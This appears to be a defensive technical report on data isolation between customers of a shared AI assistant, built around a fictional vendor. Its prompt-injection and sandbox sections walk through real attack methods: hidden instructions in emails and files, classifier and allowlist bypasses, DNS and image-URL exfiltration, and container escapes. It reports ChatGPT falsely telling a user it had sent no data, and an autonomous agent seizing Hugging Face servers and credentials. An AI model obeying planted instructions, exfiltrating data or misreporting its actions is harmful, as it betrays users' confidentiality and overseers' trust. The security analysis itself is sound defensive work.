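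Some researchers have tried to keep one cache and block only suspicious use of it. A system by Pennas and colleagues watches for text that several users share and stops further reuse when the pattern looks like an attack. Compared with a separate cache for every user, it achieved up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower delay. Separate caches for each tenant would lose less of these gains, since colleagues at Alder could still share one. *Mirage* (2026) leaves sensitive text in the shared cache and disguises the response times once somebody appears to be probing. Both systems have to detect an attack before responding, while Birch's analyst needs only one measurement to learn whether Alder has opened the proposal. Separate caches are therefore the better choice between tenants.

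Giving each tenant a separate cache doesn't hide one employee's activity from another at the same tenant. If a tenant's directors use the assistant to plan job cuts, the vendor could give them their own cache.

### When the software saves whole answers

An answer cache stores answers so that the software doesn't have to call the model again for a repeated question. A semantic cache also recognizes rewordings. It converts each new question to an embedding and, if an earlier question's embedding is close enough, returns the earlier answer.

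A mistake in an answer cache is worse than one in a prompt cache, because the other tenant receives the answer itself. If the cache compares only the questions, it can give Alder's price ceiling to a Birch clerk, as the faulty pricing tool did, even if the clerk words his question differently. The tenant filter on the document index can't prevent this, because the assistant returns the cached answer without searching the index.

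The lookup must consider only entries from the user's own tenant. Adding "Alder" to the question before embedding it isn't enough, because the new embedding would still be close to the one for Birch's question. A developer used to ordinary caches might make this mistake, because their keys must match exactly, so adding the tenant's name to the key does separate the entries.

Within a tenant, the cache also has to account for permissions and changes to documents. An answer for Alder's finance director may draw on files that the claims manager can't open, and an answer from this morning may quote a contract that Alder withdrew at noon. As in a long conversation, the software can recheck access to the source documents before it reuses an answer. A simpler option is to save only answers drawn entirely from material every tenant may search, such as the general medical reference. Even then, a saved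 answer arrives faster than a new one, which can reveal that someone has already asked the question. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) examines timing leaks from both semantic caches and prompt caches.

A cache can leak data between users even when its keys are correct. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own history. ChatGPT cached user data and reused its connections to the cache. If a request was canceled at the wrong moment, a bug in an open-source library could leave the reply on the connection, and the next person to use that connection could receive it. OpenAI found that the bug had also exposed some payment details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

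The software had requested the right record but received another user's. OpenAI's fixes included checking that the returned data belonged to the user who requested it. An assistant's vendor can do the same by storing the tenant and user IDs in every saved session, answer and conversation, and comparing them with the verified login after each read. If they differ, the software should discard the data, close the connection and raise an alarm.

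### Memories that follow a person

An assistant with long-term memory saves notes about a user, such as "prefers tables" or "is preparing the 2027 negotiation with Birch". The software may load all of a user's notes into the context or search them by similarity, as it does with document chunks. If it searches them, the search needs the same tenant filter as the document index.

Memories can leak from one tenant to another without an attack. Suppose a billing consultant works for two tenants, Alder and Birch, and uses the same email address for both accounts. If the software files his memories under that address, a note about Alder's price ceiling can appear in his work for Birch. The software should file memories under both the tenant and the user, so that each of his accounts has its own memories.

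Some assistants also save lessons from completed tasks and apply them to later ones. "Check the invoice date before the amount" is harmless, but "Birch usually accepts 8% less than its first offer" is Alder's commercial information, even if the software files it as a general tip. A model can't reliably tell these apart, so lessons should stay within the tenant unless a person at the vendor writes a general version without customer data.

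### Traces and uploaded files at Dify

A trace records each step in handling a request. Developers use traces to find out why an answer was slow or wrong. A trace may contain the whole prompt, the retrieved chunks, the tool results and the answer, so it can hold more of Alder's data than the claims manager saw on her screen.

Dify is an open-source platform for building AI applications, with a cloud service that many customers share. In June 2026, the security company Zafran described four flaws in the platform, three of which could affect other tenants of the cloud service (Shani and Zaban (2026), in *DifyTap*).

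The most damaging flaw was in the tracing system. Dify lets a developer send an application's traces to an outside monitoring service by entering that service's login details. The software checked that the person had a Dify developer account, which anyone could open on the cloud service, but not that the application belonged to the person's tenant. To redirect an application's traces, an attacker also needed its internal identifier, which Dify supplied to anybody who used the application. Once the traces were redirected, the attacker's monitoring service would receive every message and answer. The application would keep working normally, so its users would have no reason to suspect anything.

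Zafran's summary says this attack needed no authentication, but according to the technical part of its report, the attacker needs a developer account. VulnCheck's *Dify < 1.14.2 Authorization Bypass via Trace Configuration Endpoints* (2026), the public vulnerability record, also describes the attacker as an authenticated user. The difference matters little for a service with free registration, because an attacker can sign up for an account.

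Two other flaws involved uploaded files. Dify gave each file a long random identifier and normally let users open a file only if they could see the conversation it belonged to. The document preview page skipped this check, so any developer with a file's identifier could read the first 3,000 characters of another tenant's document. A user could also use an identifier to attach a colleague's file to a new message and ask the assistant to repeat the contents. In this case Dify checked the tenant but not the user, so the leak stayed within one tenant. Like ChromaDB's identifiers, these can leak, for instance through a browser's history or a stolen database.

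The fourth flaw let outsiders without an account send certain requests to an internal service that ran plugins. The service accepted any tenant identifier in the request's address because it relied on the public-facing software to check it. The flaw had the highest severity score of the four, 9.4 out of 10, but Shani and Zaban could use it for little beyond reading performance data. They considered it serious because any function that Dify later added to the service might have been open to outsiders too.

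Shani and Zaban describe what attackers could have done but report no actual attack. Dify received the first report in December 2025, released a partial fix in May 2026 and completed it in June. Zafran sells products for finding vulnerabilities, but its account includes the faulty code for the plugin flaw, and the public record supports its description of the tracing flaw.

In each of these cases, the fault was outside the document index, in separate code for previews, attachments or monitoring that needed its own authorization check. A vendor should list every function that can copy or forward conversations and make sure each one checks the tenant. Any change to where Alder's traces are sent should also require approval from an Alder administrator and trigger a notice to Alder's other administrators.

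Ordinary logs need similar care. If Alder's lawyers restrict a folder, chunks from it remain in last week's traces, where the folder's new permissions have no effect. The vendor can limit exposure by logging only times, sizes and document identifiers by default, and turning on full text for one tenant for a few hours when it investigates a fault. Full-text logs, and any copies engineers make to test new versions of the assistant, should carry a tenant label and a deletion date.

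### A model trained on somebody's files

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A vendor might fine-tune a model on insurance contracts so that it learns their vocabulary and layout. The model can also learn the contracts' content, and may later quote or paraphrase it. No search filter can remove this information, because it is in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds.

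*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), written from inside Microsoft, gives several examples of this problem. In one, a company trains a model on all its documents, including personnel files on pay. An employee outside the personnel department then asks the model about pay and learns things he has no permission to read. He might do this deliberately or just by asking an ordinary question.

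The paper's second attack needs no fine-tuning. An outsider, Bob, emails an employee, Alice, to suggest a meeting. The email hides an instruction for her assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose that number as the date. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it finds that the revenue is $7 million and suggests May 7. Alice reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and sends it. Bob learns the revenue even though the assistant looked up only what Alice was allowed to read and she approved the message herself.

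Bhatt and colleagues propose one rule for both cases. Everyone involved in an interaction must have permission to read everything that the model uses. For a model fine-tuned on a set of documents *D*, a group of users *U* may have access only if

P(*u*, *d*) = permit for every user *u* in *U* and every document *d* in *D*.

When drafting an email reply, the assistant may use only documents that the sender and every recipient can read, unless the sender explicitly agrees to an exception. The sender would need to see which documents the draft relied on before agreeing, because the draft alone didn't alert Alice.

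Neither Alder's users nor Birch's may read the other customer's private files. Under the rule, if the vendor trains one model on both sets of files, no one at either customer may use it.

Within one tenant, the rule forces a choice between training on more documents and serving more people. Suppose Birch has three kinds of files:

| Group | People in the group | Documents that all of them may read | People × documents |
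|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 5,000 | 1,000 general policies | 5,000,000 |
| Clinicians | 2,000 | The policies and 3,000 clinical guidelines | 8,000,000 |
| Personnel department | 50 | The policies and 500 salary files | 75,000 |

For each existing permission list, Microsoft's method finds the documents that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of them. It then picks the combination with the largest product in the last column. Here it would train a model for the clinicians, and the other 3,000 employees would have to use a general model. The method can miss the best combination, but guaranteeing the best one is computationally very hard when many groups overlap. Microsoft has built the method into Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own files.

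The rule may reduce the quality of the assistant's drafts even more in correspondence. If Alder's claims manager writes to a claimant, the assistant can't draw on Alder's internal guidelines without the manager's consent, and it has to use a general model because the claimant has no access to Alder's training documents. Bhatt and colleagues argue that the loss of quality is justified but don't measure it. They also leave changes in permissions to future work. If Birch moves one clinical guideline into a restricted folder, every clinician who loses access to it should also lose access to the model, at least until Birch trains a new one.

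Weaker protections include removing names from the training documents and filtering the model's answers. Bhatt and colleagues reject these as the main defense because they work only some of the time. Differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise, mathematically guarantees that adding or removing one document changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of *e*^ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, which is strong protection. But Alder may have 500 documents about the same negotiation. For a group of *k* documents, the limit becomes *e*^(*k*ε), and with *k* = 500 that is *e*⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is no protection in practice. Adding enough noise to protect the whole group would probably make the model useless.

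### Adapters, or no training at all

Bhatt and colleagues consider a separate model for each user far too expensive. A separate model for each tenant would cost less, because a vendor has far fewer tenants than users, and the vendor can reduce the cost further with adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on one tenant's documents. The vendor combines it with a shared base model when that tenant sends a request. Alder's contracts affect only Alder's adapter, which the vendor can delete when Alder leaves.

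The server must choose the adapter based on the user's verified login. If it loads Alder's adapter for a Birch user, even harmless questions could reveal Alder's information, and the text would carry no tenant label for a later check to catch. Adapters also don't enforce permissions within a tenant. If Birch trains its adapter on patient records, a hospital porter who uses it may learn something from those records, so Bhatt and colleagues' rule still applies to each adapter.

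Not training on customer data is the easiest approach to defend. The assistant can instead get facts from documents at each request, when the software can check the user's current permissions and leave out deleted files. Bhatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning can teach a model a specialized field more effectively and reduce the text it needs in each request. A vendor can get some of that benefit by training on public contracts or examples it has written itself. It could then offer an adapter to customers who ask for one, after they have chosen the training documents and the people who may use it.

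A vendor's promise not to train on customer data has to cover its model provider too. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that the company doesn't train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in. A vendor that uses OpenAI's models is the customer in this case, so it should make sure that none of its staff can opt in on its tenants' behalf.

The promise not to train on customer data also has to cover the smaller models around the assistant. A vendor might train the model that ranks search results on the documents users click, or train a safety filter on real conversations, without thinking of either as training on customer data. If the vendor fine-tuned the assistant on its own staff's documents during the internal beta, the model could reveal the vendor's salaries or sales plans to any tenant, so the vendor should replace it before the first customer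 logs in.

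## Can code run for one tenant reach another?

Alder's claims manager asks the assistant for a chart showing how much hospital prices have risen in five years. The answer depends on 6,000 invoices, and language models are poor at mechanical calculation on that scale. Lahav explains that the usual solution is to let the model write a short program, run it and read the result. Assistants produce spreadsheets and PDF files in the same way.

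The program runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that should contain only the files for this job. Another sandbox on the same server may be running a program for Birch.

The vendor should treat all this code as hostile, even though its own assistant wrote it. Birch's analyst can ask for any program he likes, and hidden text in a claimant's letter can prompt the assistant to write one during Alder's session. Teaching the assistant to refuse suspicious code won't solve the problem, so the sandbox has to contain the code whatever it does. Microsoft 365 Copilot refused to run code that inspected the environment it ran in, but Lahav got the same code to run by presenting it as part of a harmless task. Copilot examined the disguised code and refused it only in rare cases.

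### What separates one program from the next

A program can open a file or use the network only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each request to the kernel is a system call. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls.

Containers on one server share its kernel, which gives each container a separate view of files, processes and the network. Attacking Cloud Service Providers' *Containers, Kubernetes & Workload Escape* describes a container as a set of instructions telling the operating system to pretend that a program is alone, and warns against thinking of it as a wall. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a flaw in the code behind any of them may let a program escape its container.

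In 2026, a Linux flaw called Copy Fail showed how code in one container can affect others on the same server. Linux keeps recently used files in memory, and all the containers on a server share that memory. Xint, a security research group, explains that code in one container could alter the in-memory copy of a file that another container also used. The file on disk stayed the same, so a disk scan would find nothing. The attack required the two containers to share some underlying files, which an assistant's sandboxes normally do because they start from the same template. Copy Fail could also give a container full control of the server. Waight notes in *Apply Copy Fail and DirtyFrag CVE mitigations at-scale* that Linux servers in Microsoft's Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), a product for running containers, remained exposed until their operators applied a fix.

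A user-space kernel puts a layer between the program and the server. Google's gVisor, the best-known example, is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and makes a much smaller set of requests to the real kernel. An attacker usually has to break gVisor and then find a second flaw in the part of the real kernel that gVisor uses.

A small virtual machine has its own kernel, and the server's processor helps keep its memory separate from that of other machines. If Birch's analyst exploits a flaw in that kernel, he controls only his own virtual machine's kernel. To reach Alder's virtual machine, he would also need a flaw in the software that manages the virtual machines or in the processor.

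| Sandbox | What an attacker must break to reach a neighbor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel that all containers share | Very little computing power, but every serious kernel flaw needs an urgent update |
| User-space kernel | The extra layer, then usually the server's kernel | Slower work with many small files, and some software won't run |
| Small virtual machine | The software that manages the machines, or the processor | More memory, and servers that allow virtual machines to run on them |

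Virtual machines used to take too long to start to be practical for a single question. AWS designed Firecracker, its open-source software for small virtual machines, to start one in about an eighth of a second. Memory is now the bigger problem. Five hundred open sessions with 256 megabytes each may take up 128 gigabytes, much of it idle while people read their answers.

Containers alone are hard to justify when customers compete or negotiate with one another. A vendor that can't afford a virtual machine for every session could give each tenant its own virtual machine and run that tenant's sessions in containers inside it. A kernel flaw would then expose colleagues' sessions to one another, which is still bad, but wouldn't expose Alder's sessions to Birch.

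None of these designs controls which services a sandbox can contact, and several recent failures involved such services.

### The package store that connected two accounts

Programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that usually come from the internet. A company that blocks its sandboxes from the internet may run an internal store of packages instead. OpenAI had one for ChatGPT, and every sandbox could connect to it.

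Check Point found that this store could carry messages between separate ChatGPT accounts. Fadilpašić reports that the sandboxes shared the metadata attached to the store's packages, so one account's sandbox could write a message there and another's could read it. A stranger could read a user's Gmail through this hidden channel.

According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), the attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's session. This could happen if the victim pasted in a malicious prompt, opened a shared conversation that contained one, or used a custom version of ChatGPT with the instruction in its settings. The victim then had to send a message. ChatGPT answered it normally, but also fetched a command from the metadata, carried it out and left the result there for the attacker. Stealing email also required the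 victim to have connected a Gmail account. The attacker didn't need a stolen password or a server to receive the data.

The channel had closed by the time Check Point completed its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the store.

Neither account's code had to break out of its sandbox. Virtual machines would not have stopped the attack, because each would have contacted the same store. Read-only access to that store would have stopped this version of the attack, and sandboxes that only download packages have no obvious need to write to it.

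Even a read-only store can pass information between tenants if it shows download counts for each package. A program in Alder's session could download a rare package 31 times, and Birch's analyst could read 31 from the counter. This would be slow, but it would be enough to leak a short number such as a price ceiling. The vendor can avoid the problem by building common packages into the sandbox's template, but users then can't add unusual packages themselves, and the vendor has to rebuild the template when a package needs a security update.

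### Data that leaves in a name lookup

A sandbox can leak data to the internet even when it can't open a web page. Before a program contacts a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). If the nearest DNS server doesn't have the address, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches a server responsible for that name. Anyone who owns a domain can run that server and see the names that others look up under the domain. If a program puts data in the name, the lookup delivers the data to the domain's owner, even if a firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow.

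Check Point Research reported in March 2026 that ChatGPT's sandbox blocked ordinary internet connections but still allowed domain name lookups. Replies to these lookups could carry commands, so the researchers could control the sandbox remotely. These commands bypassed the model's safety checks.

The researchers demonstrated the leak with a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms. The assistant gave an ordinary-looking assessment while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and that assessment. ChatGPT showed no approval request, and when the user asked whether it had sent the data anywhere, it answered that it had not. According to the researchers, the model operated as if the sandbox couldn't send data out, so it didn't treat the lookups as a transfer. Investigators should therefore rely on network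 records and disregard the assistant's account of where data went.

OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026.

The sandbox should have no DNS at all, or a DNS server that answers only for a fixed list of internal names and never forwards queries. Limiting the number of lookups would help against the theft of large files. A domain name can have at most 253 characters, so a long contract would take hundreds of lookups, and monitoring might notice them. But a limit would not protect Alder's price ceiling, which would fit in a single lookup.

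### How ChatMate got out of Copilot's sandbox

ChatMate, the attack that gave Lahav a live channel into a Copilot user's session, broke out of the sandbox. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026) outlines how it worked. An employee uploaded a Word document containing invisible instructions, and Copilot ran the attacker's code. The code gained full administrative rights inside the sandbox, then used a separate flaw in the surrounding cloud system to take control of the server hosting it. The sandbox had no internet access, but the server did, so the attacker could open the channel from there.

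The decisive flaw was again in a service that the sandbox could contact. Microsoft's *Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) explains that a container sharing the server's network could send specially crafted requests to a service on the server. Microsoft had not meant that service to be accessible without a login.

ChatMate did not expose other companies, because no other tenant was using that server. The attacker reached what one employee could reach. If a vendor ran Alder's and Birch's sandboxes on the same server, a similar escape could expose the files in both. The vendor can limit this risk by never running two tenants' sandboxes on one server at the same time, although small tenants would then leave a lot of capacity unused.

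*AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Villamil, 2026) reports that Rubrik, the data-security company where Lahav works, found the flaw in February 2026 and that Microsoft patched it by mid-March. Microsoft's June advisory rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and listed no known exploitation. It credits Lahav and confirms that a container could take over the server. The evidence for the rest of the attack, including control of the Copilot session, comes from a demonstration by Rubrik, which sells tools for managing AI agents.

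The flaw was in a general cloud product that other companies also use to run containers, and the advisory says those customers must act to fix it. A vendor that built its sandboxes on AKS should check that its servers have the update.

### An unconfirmed report about Atlassian Rovo

The most serious claim about sandboxes in 2026 is also the least documented. It concerns Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's products for managing work and documents. On September 24, a short Reddit post claimed that simple configuration mistakes had made it possible to find other users' and tenants' Rovo sessions, connect to them and run code inside them. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) reproduces the post and adds a machine-generated summary, but no independent evidence.

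One researcher is the only source for this account. The post calls the finding critical without identifying who rated it, and OffSeq lists no confirmed fix. Atlassian promises in its general material that permission checks and tenant isolation prevent data exposure across customers, but that promise doesn't address this finding.

If the account is right, tenant isolation failed directly. The post mentions no document that a victim had to open, whereas Check Point's channel and ChatMate both depended on the victim's session taking in a planted instruction. The failure would also differ from the prompt-injection flaws that researchers disclosed in Rovo in August. According to The Hacker News (2026), those flaws exposed only data the signed-in victim could already reach.

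A vendor can check for the same mistake without settling what happened at Atlassian, by starting one sandbox for Alder and one for Birch and trying to find and contact each from the other. Both attempts should fail, even if the tester knows the other sandbox's address.

### A new sandbox for every session

The vendor should create a new sandbox for each session and destroy it afterwards. Deleting the files and reusing the sandbox is riskier, because hostile code may have changed a program or left one running to collect the next user's files.

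Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes how ChatGPT once gave each user a separate container but shared it among all the custom versions of ChatGPT that the person used. A custom version made by a stranger could therefore read or overwrite files the user had uploaded to another. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024. In the fictional vendor's product, the same design would put the billing consultant who works for both Alder and Birch at risk, because code running in his Birch session could open his Alder files.

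The vendor can give each session a new sandbox without making users wait for it to start, by keeping a few dozen empty ones ready and never reusing one after its session ends. To check that sandboxes aren't reused, a tester can leave a file and a running program in one session and look for both in the next. The test should include sessions that end in an error or a timeout, since the cleanup code may not run then.

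### Everything the sandbox can contact

The vendor's list of components that could connect two tenants should include every service that responds to requests from inside the sandbox, even if the service runs on the host server. A package store, shared folder or job queue could carry data between tenants unless each tenant has its own copy.

Architecture diagrams aren't enough to make this list, because they may omit a service that nobody expected the sandbox to use. Network settings can also look safer than they are. In 2025, the security company Eye Security examined Copilot's sandbox and found a network connection that appeared to lead to only one address, but even one address can be a risk if a powerful service answers there. The tester should try the connections from inside the sandbox with full administrative rights, because Lahav obtained those rights before attacking the server.

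### Passwords and keys within reach

Code can use any credential it finds in the sandbox, so a database password there can let it bypass the sandbox's isolation. A less visible risk is that many cloud servers have a local metadata service that supplies credentials to programs on the server, and code in the sandbox may be able to contact it.

In 2024, Wiz researchers uploaded a model to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and it ran their code when Hugging Face's shared service loaded it. They then got the server's credentials from the metadata service and gained enough access to put other customers' private models at risk. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025) describes a similar path at Replicate, a company that runs AI models for its customers. An escape from one container led to a password for a central database that held the job queue. An attacker could potentially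 have read or interfered with other customers' prompts and results.

Fiehler reports that in July 2026 an autonomous AI agent exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing system, took control at the server level and collected internal credentials before the company contained the intrusion.

The assistant's sandbox rarely needs credentials. To make the claims manager's chart, the orchestrator can fetch Alder's invoices through the ordinary tool, with its authorization check, and copy only those invoices into the sandbox. If the program must request more data while it runs, the vendor can give it a token that grants access to Alder's invoices and expires within minutes. The vendor should block the sandbox's access to the metadata service and also limit the credentials on the server, because an attacker who escapes the sandbox will look there next.

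### A network that starts closed

The sandbox's network should refuse all inbound and outbound connections by default, including DNS. Some customers will want exceptions. For example, Birch might ask for programs that download public drug prices from a website, and the vendor could put that website on an allowlist, a list of approved destinations.

An approved server can still pass data on to someone else. AIR, an AI security start-up, found this problem in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for running code in isolation. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that a specially made digital certificate could cause an approved server to contact an attacker's server and send it data. The sandbox contacted only the approved server, so its records showed nothing wrong. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited this, but couldn't rule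 it out. In October 2026, AIR's co-founder said Vercel had asked for time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the flaw.

It's safer to keep the sandbox closed and download the drug prices with a separate tool. That tool would request one fixed address that the model can't alter, then place the file in the sandbox. The program could read the prices but would have no connection for sending Birch's data out. Its output still goes into the assistant's answer, however, where a link or image might carry data away.

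Some vendors may not need to run code that the model writes at first. A claims manager mostly wants totals, averages and simple charts from invoices, and developers can write fixed tools for those in advance. The vendor could launch with only these tools and later add a sandbox for the tenants that ask for one.

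## What can a planted document make the assistant do?

A vendor that launches without a sandbox still has an assistant that reads text from strangers, searches private files and shows its answers in a browser. Researchers have stolen data in demonstrations using little more than that. Their attacks usually follow the four steps of indirect prompt injection:

1. An outsider's text enters a place the assistant reads.
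2. A search retrieves it.
3. The model treats part of it as an instruction.
4. Data leaves, or the assistant takes an action the attacker wants.

For example, a claimant's letter to Alder might contain an instruction, in white type on a white page, for the assistant to find the most that Alder will pay for a hip replacement and include the figure in the web address of an image.

### How the text gets in

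An email is the easiest document to plant because anyone can send one. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and chats. The attacker's email sat in the victim's mailbox until the victim asked Copilot an ordinary work question and the search retrieved it. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim didn't have to open the email.

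A shared file or calendar invitation can do the same. In June 2025, security research group Noma Labs found a flaw called GeminiJack in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies. An attacker could hide instructions in a shared or externally contributed document, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. An employee's routine search would then trigger the attack, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. Google has fixed the flaw. The case matters to a vendor that trusts files more than email, because a planted file can sit among a company's own documents.

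Attackers can also plant instructions in support tickets, which outsiders write and employees process. Willison (2025) summarizes a demonstration by the security company Cato Networks against Atlassian's connector for AI tools. An outsider submitted a ticket containing instructions, and when an employee later used an AI feature on it, the instructions ran with the employee's access. Birch's invoices to Alder would offer a similar route, since Alder's staff have to read them.

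The text also has to appear in the assistant's search results. For EchoLeak, the researchers wrote one long email with sections on many common office subjects and repeated the instructions in each section. They didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but Ravia reports that the email came up for questions on various topics.

An attacker can also wait for a planted chunk to be retrieved. Suppose the search retrieves the chunk for one question in 50, and Alder's staff ask ten questions a day. If the questions are independent, the chunk has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of reaching the model on a given day and about a 98% chance within 20 working days. With twenty such chunks on separate subjects, the daily chance that at least one reaches the model would be above 99%.

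### Why the model follows text it should only read

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A developer can write a database query with a blank in it, and the database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, even if it looks like a command. The flaw in Spring AI arose because the software didn't separate commands from data.

A language model has no such blank. It receives the vendor's standing instructions, the manager's question and the claimant's letter as one sequence of tokens. The orchestrator can label the letter as coming from an outsider, but the label is more text in the same sequence, and the model's response depends on the whole sequence. With GeminiJack, users' text and the system's instructions went through the same processing, according to TechRepublic's *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*. Training can make a model more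 likely to respect such labels, but it can't guarantee that the model always will.

The problem is harder because users often want the assistant to follow instructions in a document. If Alder's manager says "fill in this form as the attached guide explains", the assistant has to follow the guide. The same sentence can be a useful instruction in one request and an attack in another, depending on what the user wanted.

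Microsoft used a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to detect planted instructions before they reached Copilot. The EchoLeak researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the email's recipient and never mentioning an AI. Office email often asks people to look something up and send it somewhere, so a classifier that blocked all such requests would make the assistant useless for email. Ravia adds that good examples of real attacks are scarce, which makes such classifiers hard to train.

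### Why the tenant filter permits the theft

Even a correct tenant filter doesn't prevent this theft, because the assistant searches with the access of Alder's claims manager, who is allowed to read the price ceiling. But the claimant caused the search and will receive the result, and P(claimant, price ceiling) would be "refuse". The software never evaluates P for the claimant, because the claimant has no account and made no request.

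Ravia calls this an LLM scope violation, in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use data that the source has no right to access. It is another case of the confused deputy problem, with the assistant in the place of Hardy's compiler.

How much an attacker can steal therefore depends on whose session retrieves the planted text. At Birch, an attacker who plants an email might reach only ward schedules through a porter's account, but the whole budget through the finance director's. Careless sharing inside Birch also increases the risk from outside, because if every employee can open the old salary list, an attacker can reach it through any of them.

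### How the data gets out

Most of these attacks use a web address to carry the data. When a browser requests a picture, the server receives the full address and can record it. If the address contains Alder's price ceiling, the request delivers that figure to the server, even if no picture exists.

The EchoLeak researchers first used a link that would send data to the attacker when the victim clicked it. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The researchers then switched to an image, because the browser loads images without a click. Microsoft had an allowlist of sites from which the browser could load images, but one address on the list belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request. The browser contacted Teams, which passed the data to the attacker.

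EchoLeak therefore got past a classifier, a link filter and an allowlist, all sensible measures. The email also told its "recipient" never to mention the email, so Copilot did not list it as a source. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

Exploiting SearchLeak, which Microsoft tracks as CVE-2026-42824, took one click but no planted document. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that a link to Copilot's search page could contain a question, which Copilot treated as instructions. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so a careful employee or an ordinary link scanner would have been unlikely to flag it.

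The attack then exploited a delay in Copilot's output filter. Copilot made images in an answer harmless only after it had finished writing. But the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. That request went to Bing, which was on the allowlist, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address. The demonstration stole only an email's title, but a title may contain a login code for another account.

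Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, its highest category, although The Next Web gives it a severity score of only 6.5 out of 10. A team that prioritizes fixes by score alone could rank this one too low. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* notes that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and that nobody had reported active exploitation.

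Cato's researchers, some of whom had found EchoLeak at a company that Cato later bought, returned to Copilot in 2026. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents three more zero-click attacks. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, each began with an unread email but sent the data out differently:

- Copilot placed the data in an image address, and Bing passed it on.
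- Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with the data in a link, and Microsoft's own background software later opened the link.
- Copilot ran code that got around the sandbox's network restrictions and sent the data directly to an outside server.

Cato reported these flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026, after Microsoft had repaired SearchLeak. That repair had evidently left another route through Bing open. Microsoft fixed the code route on September 17, the file route on November 11 and the image route on November 15. The last fix came at least 87 days after Cato's report, so a vendor should be able to turn off a feature while it fixes the flaw.

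The exits differ in which machine sends the data, and an allowlist in the browser covers only one of them.

| Exit | What sends the data out | Does the browser's image allowlist stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Link in the answer | The user's browser, after a click | No, because the list covers only images |
| Image from the attacker's site | The user's browser, automatically | Yes |
| Image through an approved service | That service's server | No |
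| Tool that opens web pages | The assistant's server | No |
| Link in a saved file | Software that processes the file | No |
| Code in the sandbox | The sandbox, or the server that hosts it | No |
| Reply on the outsider's own ticket | Nothing, since the attacker can read the ticket | No |

The ticket route comes from the demonstration that Willison describes. It would work even if all internet traffic were blocked, because the data never leaves the product. An assistant that answers claimants' letters could leak data in the same way, since its replies are supposed to reach outsiders.

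An attacker may also want the assistant to change something. The attack in the support-ticket demonstration could alter the company's records as well as copy them. If Alder's assistant can update suppliers' details, a planted invoice might make it replace Birch's bank account number with the attacker's. Nothing confidential would leave Alder, so a system that watches only for data theft would miss the change. Alder might not notice until Birch asks why it hasn't been paid.

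### A switch that left the door open

An assistant can still reach the internet after an administrator turns off web search, as PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows. The AI security company tested Rovo with a guide to organizing work tickets, a file that a user might find online and upload. Hidden text in the file made Rovo collect tickets and documents, add their contents to a web address and open it without asking for approval.

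The attack worked even with web search turned off for the whole organization, because that setting disabled searching but not the tool for opening search results. When the user returned to the chat, it showed only the suggested changes to the tickets, with no sign of the theft. PromptArmor also found that Rovo displayed images from its answers, which could have given an attacker a second way to send data out.

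PromptArmor says it informed Atlassian on May 23, 2026 and received thanks and a case number, but heard nothing more despite sending two reminders. It published its findings on August 5, when the attack still worked. The Hacker News could not confirm a later fix and notes that PromptArmor is the only source for the bypass of the web-search setting. PromptArmor benefits from such findings because it sells monitoring of other companies' AI products, but a customer could check the bypass by turning off web search and asking the assistant to open a harmless page on a server the customer controls.

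Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes another route into Rovo, a link that put the attacker's instructions into Rovo's chat when a user clicked it. Rovo then searched for internal data and sent it out through its own research agent, which could browse websites in several steps. The researchers needed few tricks to get past safeguards. The Hacker News reports that Atlassian closed this route on July 8, 2026, about four weeks before PromptArmor published its own route.

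With RovoBlast, an attacker could use the same link against any number of Atlassian customers at once. The attacker could leave the organization's identifier out of the link, and Atlassian's software filled in the default organization of whoever clicked. No tenant could see another's data this way.

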